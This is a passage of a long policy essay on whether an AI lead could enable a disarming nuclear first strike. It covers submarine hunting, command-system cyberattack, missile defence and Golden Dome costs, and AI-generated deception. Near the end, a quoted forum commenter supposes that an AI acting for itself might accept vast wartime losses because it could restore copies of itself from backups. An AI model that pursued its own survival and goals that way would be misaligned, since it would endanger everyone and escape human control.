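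The physical objections hold even if AI improves. A better program can get more information from a recording, but it can't recover a sound that never reached the microphone. It is less clear how close today's military programs are to that limit, because governments keep their best recordings and results secret. Press's history of Soviet submarines is a reason to be wary of public estimates, and he thinks it unwise for any country to stake its whole deterrent on submarines staying hidden.

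Cote (2019) argues that how easily submarines can be found has always depended on whose they are and who is looking for them. The United States can lose track of its rivals' submarines while its own remain safe, because its boats are quieter and have easier access to the open ocean. Britain's boats are also quiet, but only one is on patrol, so an enemy that managed to follow it from port would not have to find any others at sea. Against the United States, an enemy would have to follow several submarines from port and keep track of them all at once.

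## Cutting command links and intercepting surviving missiles

An attacker that cannot find every submarine might still prevent retaliation. It could stop the launch order from reaching surviving weapons, which would lower *c* in the formula *N* × *s* × *c* × *p*, or shoot down missiles after launch, which would lower *p*.

### From warning to launch

In the United States, the process of ordering retaliation begins when infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile. Ground radars then track the missile. Command centres compare the reports and connect the president with senior officers, but the president alone decides whether to retaliate. Officers send the order by several routes to missile crews, bombers and submarines, and the crews check that it is genuine before they act.

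*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that this process relies on more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Most of them also serve ordinary military operations, so an attack on communications in a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear one.

The nuclear command system has to satisfy what Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the "always/never rule". Nuclear weapons must always be usable when the president orders it, and never without that order. The two demands conflict because an attacker can try to stop an authorised launch by blocking any of the codes and checks that prevent an unauthorised one.

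| Step | What an attacker might try | What the defender can fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the attack | Blind satellites, jam radars, falsify data | Other kinds of sensor, including detectors of nuclear explosions |
| Deciding | Kill or isolate the leader, spread confusion | Successors, deep bunkers, airborne command posts |
| Sending the order | Destroy or jam transmitters, disrupt networks | Other frequencies, other routes, older equipment |
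| Carrying it out | Make crews doubt that the order is genuine | Instructions prepared in advance |

Countries differ in how much backup their nuclear command systems have. Russia's system, like America's, is vast and dates largely from the Cold War. China's is simpler and has less old hardware to replace. India and Pakistan keep their command centres close to their capitals, and Saltini and colleagues note concern that this leaves single points of failure.

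### Could AI-aided hackers block the order?

Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. AI could help attackers find flaws in software, enter a rival's networks, disable its warning systems and disrupt its orders. Hays explains that many American nuclear command components are only now changing from analogue to digital, which makes them faster and easier to connect but exposes them to kinds of attack that did not threaten the old equipment.

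The number of backup systems is a poor guide to how well they would resist an attack. Suppose an order can travel by ten routes and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each. If the routes fail independently, the attacker blocks all ten about 35 per cent of the time. If AI raised the chance for each route to 99 per cent, the attacker would block all ten about 90 per cent of the time. Routes that run the same software might all fail because of one flaw. A single radio link with no digital parts could therefore add more protection than several extra modern ones, because malware could not infect it.

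An attacker would also have to get into these networks long before the strike and stay there undetected. If the defender found the intrusion, it might repair the flaw or conclude that an attack was coming. The attacker could not rehearse on the real network, because a test might look like the beginning of a first strike. It would have to practise on a model built from incomplete knowledge of some of the world's most secret systems. The defender can also use AI to search its own software for flaws, and nobody knows yet which side will gain more from AI. As of late 2026 there is no public evidence that anyone has used AI to break into a nuclear command network, although both attacker and victim would have reason to hide it.

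How long the attacker must block the order depends on the weapon. A 20-minute delay could let incoming warheads destroy missiles in their silos before the order arrives, but it would make almost no difference to a submarine on patrol, which can wait. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack might buy time to track submarines and mobile launchers, but Stefanick's hypothetical submarine hunt took weeks even on generous assumptions. Engineers would probably restore some kind of radio link sooner than that.

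AI would help an attacker less against physical command posts. It might make mobile posts on land easier to track and airborne ones easier to target. Some bunkers, however, are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon even if the attacker knows where they are. The antennas and cables that connect a bunker to the outside are easier to destroy. The curvature of the earth limits how far away surveillance radar can detect an aircraft, which helps to protect airborne posts once they have taken off.

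An attacker might do better by misleading the people who give the orders. Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that an adversary could fake a leader's voice, manipulate the signs analysts treat as warnings of attack, or exploit people's tendency to trust machines under stress. Shanahan, a retired American general, saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Saltini and colleagues, writing two months earlier, thought it highly likely that integration had already begun. They based this partly on partnerships between AI companies and American nuclear laboratories, which are weak evidence about launch networks. But false information can reach a president through ordinary intelligence reports even if the command system contains no AI. Deceiving a government is also dangerous for the attacker, since a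 confused government might launch when it would otherwise have waited.

### Retaliation without a leader

Killing the leadership may not prevent retaliation either. The crew of a British missile submarine can fire without a code from London. Each new prime minister handwrites a letter of last resort, with a copy for the safe of each of the four submarines. If the commander of the submarine on patrol concludes that an attack has destroyed the country, the commander opens the letter and follows its instructions, which may be to retaliate, hold fire, join an allied navy or use the commander's own judgement. Prime ministers keep their choice secret, and officials destroy the letters unopened when a new prime minister takes over.

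An attacker that destroyed London and every British transmitter would therefore create the conditions in which the commander opens the letter. It could hope the orders inside were not to retaliate, but it would have no way to find out. The arrangement offers no protection if the attacker has already sunk the submarine.

Russia's fallback is Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union introduced in the mid-1980s. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would activate it in a crisis, and sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the flashes, shocks and radiation of nuclear explosions. If the sensors detected explosions and the General Staff had stopped responding, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew would fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders in flight to the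 surviving forces.

Winter-Levy describes Perimeter as a system designed to trigger retaliation automatically. But Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, said people in the bunker still made the final decision. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system still existed, but its present condition is secret. With Perimeter, an attacker gains much less by killing Russia's leaders or cutting their telephone lines. The system cannot replace missiles already destroyed, however, and the attacker could also try to hit the command rockets.

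### Launching before the warheads land

Launch on warning protects silo-based missiles better than any bunker if the strike is slow enough. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and American satellites and forward radars would detect a launch within about a minute. If leaders need 15 minutes to assess the warning and decide, they have about 14 minutes left to send the order and fire the missiles before the attacker's warheads reach the silos.

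An attacker can shorten the warning time by firing from closer range. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale argues that missiles from submarines near the coast, or weapons already in orbit, could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to respond. Cyberattacks, a strike on the leadership and attacks staged to look like another country's could delay the response further.

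This timetable is harder to achieve against hundreds of silos than against a capital city. Targeting each of China's silos with two warheads would require the load of seven to nine American missile submarines. The United States has 14, some of which are always in port, and China's new silo fields lie far from the sea. Sending most of the fleet close to China would increase the risk of discovery. The attacker could make up the shortfall with missiles launched from farther away, but then the first explosions would warn China while many of its silos were still intact. Weapons in orbit would avoid this problem only if the attacker could disguise them, since the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons there.

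AI could give the defender some of this time back. Saltini and colleagues expect it to combine readings from many sensors, confirm real attacks sooner and reduce false alarms. Saving a few minutes might affect silos' survival more than a comparable improvement in the attacker's ability to find targets, because the attacker already knows where the silos are. But a quicker assessment is useful only if leaders have good reason to trust it.

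### Why large attacks overwhelm missile defences

A ballistic missile is vulnerable for different reasons at different points in its flight. In the boost phase, it is large and its burning engines make it easy to see, but modern solid-fuel missiles finish this phase in less than three minutes. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 45 minutes, depending on the route. In the terminal phase, they fall through the atmosphere in less than a minute, so an interceptor must already be close to the target and can protect only a small area.

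The midcourse phase gives the defender the most time to intercept a missile, but decoys also work best then. There is no air to slow a light object, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can make decoys that look like warheads, or enclose the warhead in a balloon too. The atmosphere strips light decoys away, but by then the defender has almost no time left to act.

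Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system that now defends the whole continental United States. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each interceptor carries a kill vehicle, a device about 1.4 metres long that steers itself into the target. The kill vehicle detects the objects ahead only about a minute before the collision, and they appear as points of light until the last few seconds.

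The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) reports that the system destroyed its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. The testers designed these tests to succeed. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, none involved several attacking missiles at once, and any decoys were deliberately much brighter or dimmer than the warhead. The success rate in a war could be far below 55 per cent.

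Operators would compensate by firing four or five interceptors at every object that might be a warhead. If each interceptor had an independent 55 per cent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 96 per cent of the time. But at four per object, the whole stock would cover only 11 objects, so one missile with a warhead and ten good decoys could exhaust it. Firing more interceptors also does not help if they share a design fault or all pursue the same decoy.

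An enemy can also attack the defence itself, which relies on a small number of large radars. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and the main tracking radars could not follow warheads behind it.

### Why a weak defence could still matter

As Kent's 1991 calculation showed, a missile defence can do much more against a force depleted by a first strike. Better sorting of warheads from decoys could also help most then. Suppose a country has 100 missiles, each carrying one warhead and nine convincing decoys, and an attack destroys 96 of the missiles. The attacker has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of destroying its target. An AI program correctly identifies 90 per cent of the warheads and mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for warheads.

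| Missiles launched | Warheads arriving if the defence cannot recognise decoys | Warheads arriving with the AI program |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 98 | about 88 |
| 4 | about 1.7 | about 0.4 |

The AI program barely matters against the full force, because there are too few interceptors even for the real warheads. It raises the chance of stopping all four survivors from roughly one in ten to more than six in ten. That would still leave more than a one-in-three chance of losing at least one city.

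One surviving submarine would change the result completely. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* puts the load of a Russian missile submarine at 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. Interceptors could stop missiles from a few missed silos or launchers, but an attacker would still have to neutralize nearly all the submarines first.

China therefore has the most reason to worry, because it has fewer warheads and submarines than Russia. The Arms Control Association, in *Trump's Misguided "Golden Dome" Gambit*, argues that China might be unable to retaliate if an effective defence could "mop up" what survived an American first strike. According to the physicists' study, the United States had planned 60 ships able to carry missile interceptors, with scores or hundreds of the newest type aboard. Together with the interceptors in Alaska and California, these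 would far outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive.

The ships' interceptors might not be good at stopping surviving missiles. One destroyed an intercontinental-range target in a November 2020 test, but under highly favourable conditions, and the same decoys could fool it. But a Chinese planner could not rely on this weakness lasting for the 20 years or more that a new missile force must stay in service.

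#### What AI could do about decoys

Machine learning could help missile defenses combine radar and infrared readings, predict where an object is heading, and detect small differences in how warheads and decoys move or cool. It could also identify sooner which objects a commander can ignore, leaving time to fire again after a miss.

But a program needs examples to learn from, and Winter-Levy points out that rivals have good reason to hide how their decoys behave. They could even alter their missile tests so that an American program learns the wrong patterns. If a balloon completely conceals what is inside it, even a better program cannot tell what is there. The 90 per cent accuracy in the example would be plausible against a decoy the program had seen many times, but a country might save its best decoys for a war.

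### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including those from Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, has begun with a narrower goal. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September 2026 that the first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to protect against an attack by a "rogue nation" or a decapitation strike, meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, would add lasers and other directed-energy weapons, new sensors and new communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

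Protecting American leaders long enough for them to order retaliation would make it more certain, which is a traditional aim of deterrence. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank that supports the programme, lists a guaranteed second strike among the programme's purposes and considers a layered defence "achievable today". But Moscow and Beijing cannot assume that the United States would hold back interceptors built to protect the president while their own surviving missiles flew towards American cities. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* describes a massive first strike by either government in response to the programme as hard to imagine, and predicts new weapons designed to get past the shield instead.

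#### Interceptors in space

The most ambitious part of Golden Dome would place interceptors in orbit to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release any decoys. An interceptor can do this only if it is within reach of the launch site during those few minutes. Because satellites in low orbit constantly move relative to the ground, nearly all of the interceptors would be out of range when a missile launched.

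The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system meeting Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the estimate assumes 7,800 interceptors in orbit, enough to engage only ten missiles at a time, or 780 per missile. The interceptors would cost $743 billion, partly because each lasts only about five years, so the country would need about 30,000 over the period. Defense One (2026) reported that the total would fall to $448 billion without the space layer.

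In *Golden Dome*, Lamb and Grego (2025) give figures from the American Physical Society study that Lamb chaired and Grego co-chaired. Stopping four liquid-fuelled North Korean missiles would take at least 1,600 orbiting interceptors, even if every interceptor worked and the system fired automatically without checking that the threat was real. Stopping ten solid-fuelled missiles aimed anywhere in the continental United States would take about 40,000. The budget office's estimate for ten missiles is much lower, which shows how sensitive these estimates are to burn time and other assumptions. Neither system could stop a large Russian or Chinese attack. At the budget office's ratio, stopping 100 missiles launched together from one region would take about 78,000 interceptors.

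A disarming strike would also leave fewer missiles for this layer to intercept. If only a handful survived and they launched from one area, a constellation that could engage ten might have enough interceptors within reach. This is why pimpale treats missile defence as what makes a first strike workable, and proposes about 100,000 interceptors in space. At the budget office's average of $22 million each, they would cost $2.2 trillion every five years, so the proposal depends on AI making them far cheaper.

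#### Money and progress

Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at about $185 billion through 2035 and says outside estimates misunderstand the design. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has refused the budget office's requests for briefings, so nobody outside can check his claim. His figure is probably lower because the planned system is smaller than the one Trump ordered, or because other budgets will pay for parts of it. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) cites an estimate of $3.6 trillion over 20 years for a more expansive system.

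Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. Trump asked for another $18 billion through a separate budget bill, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that it was unlikely to pass.

The space interceptors are the least certain part. Guetlein announced in August that all 12 companies in the competition had passed its first milestone, which involved ground tests of components. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă* cites a later Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had dropped several of them from parts of the competition, including SpaceX from the work on software to coordinate the satellites. Flight tests are due to start in 2027. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reports that Guetlein now regards the interceptors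 as optional, to be built only if industry can offer an affordable price.

Independent physicists are sceptical of the goal at any likely price. In the April 2026 talk *The "Golden Dome"*, Grego argued that redirecting midcourse defences against Russia and China would be "costly but ineffective". The American Physical Society study forecasts that the existing system will remain unreliable for 15 years against all but the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. This also weakens the case for using the system after a first strike, since surviving Russian or Chinese missiles would probably carry better decoys than North Korea's. The study did not examine how a very rapid advance in AI might change the forecast.

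### Weapons that go around the shield

A country that fears missile defences can choose weapons those defences cannot reach. Russia designed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered drone first known as Status-6, to carry a nuclear warhead thousands of miles underwater to an enemy coast. It never enters space or appears on missile-warning radar, so interceptors in Alaska or in orbit could not stop it. It would take far longer than a missile to arrive, but slow retaliation can still deter an attack.

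Russia has also announced Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and gliders that manoeuvre through the atmosphere at very high speed. In 2021 China reportedly tested a glider that travelled part way round the world in orbit, which would let it approach from directions where the United States has fewer sensors. A state could also fire short-range missiles from ships or smuggle a weapon into the enemy's country in advance.

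These weapons counter only the last step of a disarming strike, the interception of surviving missiles. An attacker could still destroy Poseidons in port, along with the submarines that carry them, and a crew at sea would need an order or prior instructions to release one. But if even a few were already on patrol, an attacker with a perfect missile shield would still have to find them in the ocean.

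## How certain an attacker could be of success

An attacker could be very likely to destroy any given silo, launcher or submarine and still have little chance of destroying all of them. Suppose a hypothetical rival has 300 silos, 100 mobile launchers and 6 submarines, and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of these 406 targets. The chance that nothing survives is 0.99 to the power of 406, or about 2 per cent, and on average about four targets survive. If the chance of destroying each target rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance that nothing survives rises to about 67 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying everything, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 3,850 per target.

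Missile defences improve these odds but don't remove the problem. If four surviving missiles are launched with three warheads each, and the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, the chance that it stops all 12 is about 28 per cent. That interception rate is far higher than the American system has achieved in tests.

The table combines the two calculations. It assumes that each surviving silo or launcher fires three warheads, that each surviving submarine fires 80, and that launch orders always arrive.

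| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that no warhead lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.1 | 2% | 32% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 67% | 89% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 96% | 99% |

Two Minuteman warheads aimed at each silo, with a 96 per cent chance of destroying it, would leave about 12 of the 300 silos intact. If warheads fail independently, the attacker would need five per silo for a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 300. That would take 1,500 of the 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed.

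To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to complete several steps before it moves, as Horowitz explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). If detecting, identifying, reporting, reaching and destroying the launcher each succeed 99 per cent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only 95 per cent of the time.

A bolt from the blue would be easier because, as pimpale observes, the attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. But if two of the six submarines are on patrol and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of sinking each, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one survives, even if the attacker destroys every other target. The attacker may also have to disarm more than one country. An enemy of the United States would have to consider the British and French submarines too, since the NATO treaty commits the allies to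 defend one another.

### A flaw shared by every detection

These calculations assume that each miss is independent of the others. But if one program finds all the targets, its mistakes are likely to have a common cause, which can improve the attacker's chance of complete success. Suppose the program is right about 99 per cent of targets on average, but gets either every target right or every target wrong. The attacker then has a 99 per cent chance of destroying everything, instead of the 2 per cent chance with independent misses, and a 1 per cent chance of missing everything and facing the rival's whole arsenal.

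The greater danger is a flaw that has never appeared in the attacker's measurements. A program might learn to recognise launchers partly by the supply trucks that follow them in peacetime, and be right every time anyone could check. It could then miss every launcher in a crisis if the rival sends them out without the trucks.

Let *f* be the probability that some such flaw exists, *a* the chance of destroying each target if it doesn't, and *n* the number of targets. If the flaw would ruin the attack, the chance of complete success is

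(1 − *f*) × *a*^*n*.

With *f* at 5 per cent, increasing *a* from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent raises the chance of success from about 63 to 91 per cent, but no further increase in *a* can raise it above 95 per cent.

More sensors help only if they do not share the flaw. Someone has to tell the software how to weigh a radar image against an intercepted message, and what a moving launcher should look like. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that any method of combining information is limited by the assumptions built into it, and that wrong assumptions would mislead even a superintelligent AI. Such an AI could presumably question more of its assumptions than human analysts can, which would lower *f*, but neither the AI nor its owners could easily show how low *f* had become.

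### Why nobody can rehearse the whole attack

An attacker can practise parts of a disarming strike by firing test missiles and tracking the real targets in peacetime. Press describes how the United States learned its adversaries' routes, patrol areas and communication habits, then practised following them on their actual patrols. A navy that had trailed every enemy submarine for a year would have good evidence about its ability to track them.

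An attacker could not rehearse the whole operation, because a full rehearsal would look like an attack. It therefore could not find out beforehand whether hundreds of weapons would arrive on schedule while hackers disrupted the enemy's communications and submarines closed in on their targets. Nor could it observe how the enemy's crews would behave after the first explosion. A simulation could cover these things, but only by using the attacker's own assumptions about them, so a mistaken assumption that would ruin the plan would probably make the simulation wrong too.

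Even the parts of a strike that an attacker can practise would need thousands of trials. To be 95 per cent sure that a tracking system misses no more than one target in 3,850, the attacker would need about 11,500 independent trials without a single miss. Following the same launcher down the same road a hundred times does not count as a hundred independent trials. To record a miss, the attacker must also learn from another source that the launcher was there.

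A similar argument took place in the 1980s over America's silos. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) examined how much could go wrong for a Soviet attacker. Scientific American, which published the article, summarised it as concluding that the silos' vulnerability was exaggerated. *ICBM vulnerability*, an American physics paper, also emphasised the uncertainties and allowed that the silos might still be survivable, but it concluded that they would "certainly be vulnerable" by the mid-1990s. Uncertainty about a weapon's accuracy is weak protection because engineers can reduce it by testing and improving the weapon, but they have no comparable way to reduce uncertainty about an operation that can happen only once.

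### How a leader might judge the claim that nothing is missing

Lalwani asked listeners of 80,000 Hours to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To be that certain, she said, the United States would also have to be certain that it had seen through every Chinese countermeasure.

An attacker can check its estimate of how many weapons there are to find by comparing lists from two separate sources. Suppose satellites have located 90 launchers and human agents have located 50, with 45 on both lists. The satellites have found nine-tenths of the launchers the agents know about, so there are probably about 100 in all, and the satellites have missed about ten. Even if all 50 of the agents' launchers were on the satellite list, the satellites could still be missing as many as 6 per cent of the total. A launcher in a tunnel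 that neither source knows about would not affect the comparison.

The president might also ask why the system reports that it has found the last submarine, but the answer may not help much. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that even the engineers who build generative AI models struggle to work out what reasoning produced a particular output.

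People can also trust a machine too much. Horowitz describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which participants monitored a system, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when other indicators, which were always right, contradicted it. Horowitz calls this automation bias, and thinks it is most likely when a technology is new and people expect more of it than it can do. A period of excessive distrust may follow. Experience eventually brings expectations into line with how well the technology works.

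There are no past disarming nuclear strikes on which to test an AI system, so the president would have to judge it by its record on other problems, such as finding hostages or predicting troop movements. A long run of correct answers would be real evidence of the system's ability and might be very persuasive in a crisis. But it would be weaker evidence of how the system would perform against a rival that had spent years preparing to fool it.

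### Geist's case that AI also helps the hider

Geist (2023) argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if it leaves retaliatory forces safe. One of his main reasons is that AI can improve deception as well as detection.

Geist and Blumenthal had explained how this might work four years earlier. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces fakes and another tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves by training against the other. The method became famous for producing photographs of people who do not exist, but it could also produce convincing sensor readings of missile launchers. It could also help design scenes that make no sense to people or machines, which an army could create in the field with decoys, false radio traffic and carefully placed real equipment. Geist and Blumenthal called automated planners of such deceptions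 "fog of war machines".

The defender has an advantage because it can record its own forces as often as it likes, while the attacker has to rely on limited information, some of it planted. A program that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, and a careful defender could spoil these by adding signs of fakery to its real signals. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of Geist's book, adds that a defender can test many countermeasures in simulations of its own forces, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which ones it will meet.

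Geist also proposes what he calls engineered multistability. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review, explains this as making each piece of intelligence support several conflicting conclusions, none of which the enemy can quickly confirm or rule out. The defender then only needs to keep the attacker from settling on one account of where the weapons are, rather than make the attacker believe a particular lie.

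Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) reports that militaries are rapidly developing and using generative AI to fake radar, acoustic and heat signatures. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND study that Geist co-wrote, advises the American military to look for ways to use AI for deception.

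But a false image has to reach the attacker's sensors, and software alone can't get one to a radar satellite. The defender has to put a physical decoy or a transmitter in the right place. The defender also knows its own forces better than it knows the attacker's sensors, so it may imitate a launcher's shape and heat perfectly while the attacker is listening to the crew's radios. Geist and Blumenthal acknowledge that a deception is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it, because the defender has spent effort on a trick that no longer protects it.

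### Could the calculation be too hard for any computer?

Geist's other argument comes from computer science. He doubts that any computer, however powerful, can reliably work out where everything is from a mass of sensor data.

Part of the difficulty is unreliable data. Sensors fail, agents lie and analysts make mistakes, so a program needs some theory of which reports to discount. Lin explains that it cannot get that theory from the reports alone, because any data it used to check them might be unreliable too.

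The remaining difficulty is the number of possibilities. Suppose a satellite photographs ten identical vehicles on each of three passes, and the attacker wants to know which vehicle went where. There are 3.6 million ways to match the vehicles in the first photograph with those in the second, and about 13 trillion ways to match all three. With two photographs, a computer can always find the best match quickly, without trying every possibility. With three or more, no known method is fast in every case. More data can rule out false answers, but it can also make the calculation much longer, and the answer is useless if the launchers have moved by the time it arrives.

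Lin thinks highly of the book but sees two ways around this obstacle. The results from computer science concern the worst cases, which may be rare on real battlefields. A program can also often find an approximate answer quickly, with a guaranteed limit on how far it falls short of the best one.

Both are good reasons to expect AI to be useful in ordinary warfare, but they are weaker reasons to expect it to help with a disarming strike, because a nearly correct picture may still leave out a submarine. The defender can also deliberately create the worst cases by moving decoys and launchers in ways that are especially hard to untangle. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that deception programs might exploit the shortcuts that approximate methods rely on.

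An attacker may be able to avoid the calculation. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that a very intelligent AI is less likely to break a fundamental limit than to find an unexpected way around the assumptions that make the limit matter. If it could read the launcher crews' orders, for example, it would not have to match any photographs. Winter-Levy was also unwilling to go as far as Geist on this point. No known program can promise a quick and correct answer every time, but computer scientists have not shown that finding a hundred particular launchers is beyond a very capable AI. The argument from deception is stronger because it does not depend on the problem being impossible.

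### Press's reply

Press expects AI to favour those hunting for nuclear weapons. He accepts that early image-recognition programs were easy to fool, but thinks they will become harder to fool as they train on more examples of real launchers and submarines. He adds that even people who doubt AI's value to an attacker concede that those who operate nuclear forces will become less confident that their weapons can survive.

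Deception does not solve this problem for the defender. The defender's commander knows which launchers are real, but not whether the enemy knows. If the decoys have failed, the enemy has strong reason to hide it. So an attacker might be much too uncertain to strike while the defender still fears a strike.

Geist and Blumenthal largely agree. They predict a "deception-dominant world" in which countries are more nervous than today and can no longer tell whether attack or defence has the advantage. Even sincere attempts at openness might fail, because each side would suspect that what the other showed it was fake. They still disagree with Press about whether nuclear forces are really becoming easier to find. Public evidence can't resolve this. Press says that nobody outside a few offices in the Pentagon can measure the current balance precisely, and that even the Russians and Chinese are probably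 unsure how well their forces would survive.

### Two cities or twenty

So far, success has meant that nothing gets through. Some strategists think this standard is too strict, because a strike that only partly disarms a rival could still save millions of lives.

Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Theorists of assured destruction, the majority among academics, think the number of surviving weapons hardly matters unless the attacker is very confident of destroying them all. If the United States destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, about 180 would remain, enough to ruin the United States. These theorists consider preparing for such an attack pointless and dangerous, because it frightens the rival without making anyone safer.

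Advocates of damage limitation think there is an enormous difference between losing two American cities and losing twenty. The US government has long taken this view, though fewer academics do. Advocates also argue, as Gray and Payne did in 1980, that being able to limit damage makes American threats to escalate more credible.

If a nuclear war has begun or is certain to begin, the advocates of damage limitation are hard to argue with, because a government that could save eighteen cities and chose not to would have failed its people. But if the choice is between peace and a war that will probably destroy two cities, the assured-destruction theorists are more persuasive, because few leaders would see saving eighteen cities as a gain when they could have kept all twenty by doing nothing.

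The disagreement matters most in a crisis, which falls between these cases. In the earlier example, peace was worth 0 and being struck first −100. If a leader rates the loss of two cities at −80, a first strike expected to result in that loss makes sense only if the chance of being attacked seems higher than 80 per cent. For a leader who rates the same loss at −20, the threshold is 20 per cent.

Both schools also have to allow for shared errors. An average loss of two cities might mean that two is the likely result, or it might mean a 95 per cent chance of losing none and a 5 per cent chance of losing forty. The second is closer to the truth if the main risk is a single hidden flaw. An attack planned to limit damage would then usually succeed completely, but would occasionally bring on the full retaliation it was meant to prevent.

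As Winter-Levy says, how much damage is acceptable is a political question. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to succeed to justify the risk. In the comments, its author adds that a democratic government would need to be almost sure of escaping a catastrophic response, while an authoritarian one might accept greater losses for long-term security. A commenter suggests that an AI acting for itself might tolerate far greater losses, since it could restore copies of itself from backups after the war.

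## Whether an AI lead could outrun countermeasures

An attacker who can't be sure of disarming a rival today might hope that AI will change this within ten years by improving satellites, interceptors and software together. But the rival would be changing its own forces in the meantime. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is therefore how fast AI progress turns into military advantage compared with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage arrives first, it opens a window of vulnerability, a period in which the rival's forces are exposed because its protections haven't kept up with the attacker's technology.

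Suppose a state takes *A* years to turn an advance in AI into a working system. Its rival notices after *D* years and needs another *R* years to respond. The rival is then exposed for

*D* + *R* − *A*

years, or not at all if the result is zero or less. If a satellite network takes five years to build, a rival that notices after one year and needs two more to hide its launchers will be ready in time. But if a new program can search existing photographs within six months, and the rival doesn't notice for two years, the same response leaves it exposed for three and a half years.

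### Pimpale's argument from cost

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most detailed case that a state leading in AI could outrun countermeasures, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He starts from the claim that expense, not physics, has so far ruled out a disarming strike. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold.

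He expects this because much of the work in aerospace is done at desks. A star tracker, the camera a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, and the maker has to recover those costs from a small number of sales. Military equipment also needs more paperwork and staff with security clearances, whereas a government would have to clear an AI only once.

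A state with such savings could pursue several huge projects at once. It could build radar and laser satellites and underwater drones to find submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors to stop whatever survived the first strike. Its rival could add silos, submarines and mobile launchers, or sabotage the leader's AI programme, but would still pay the old prices for its weapons. Eventually the rival could no longer keep up, and the leader would have enormous leverage over it even without attacking.

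Pimpale illustrates the change with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. Every dollar spent on missiles then forces the other side to spend ten, a larger disadvantage for the defender than Kent found in 1964. If the interceptor's price falls to $100,000 and the missile's stays the same, the other side has to spend only ten cents for every dollar spent on missiles.

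This example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold saving, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

### How much cheaper could AI make an interceptor?

Pimpale's own evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21 or 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of what they sell, including technicians, materials and parts. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by only a factor of two or three. The companies would also have to cut their direct costs by 97 or 98 per cent to reduce total costs a hundredfold.

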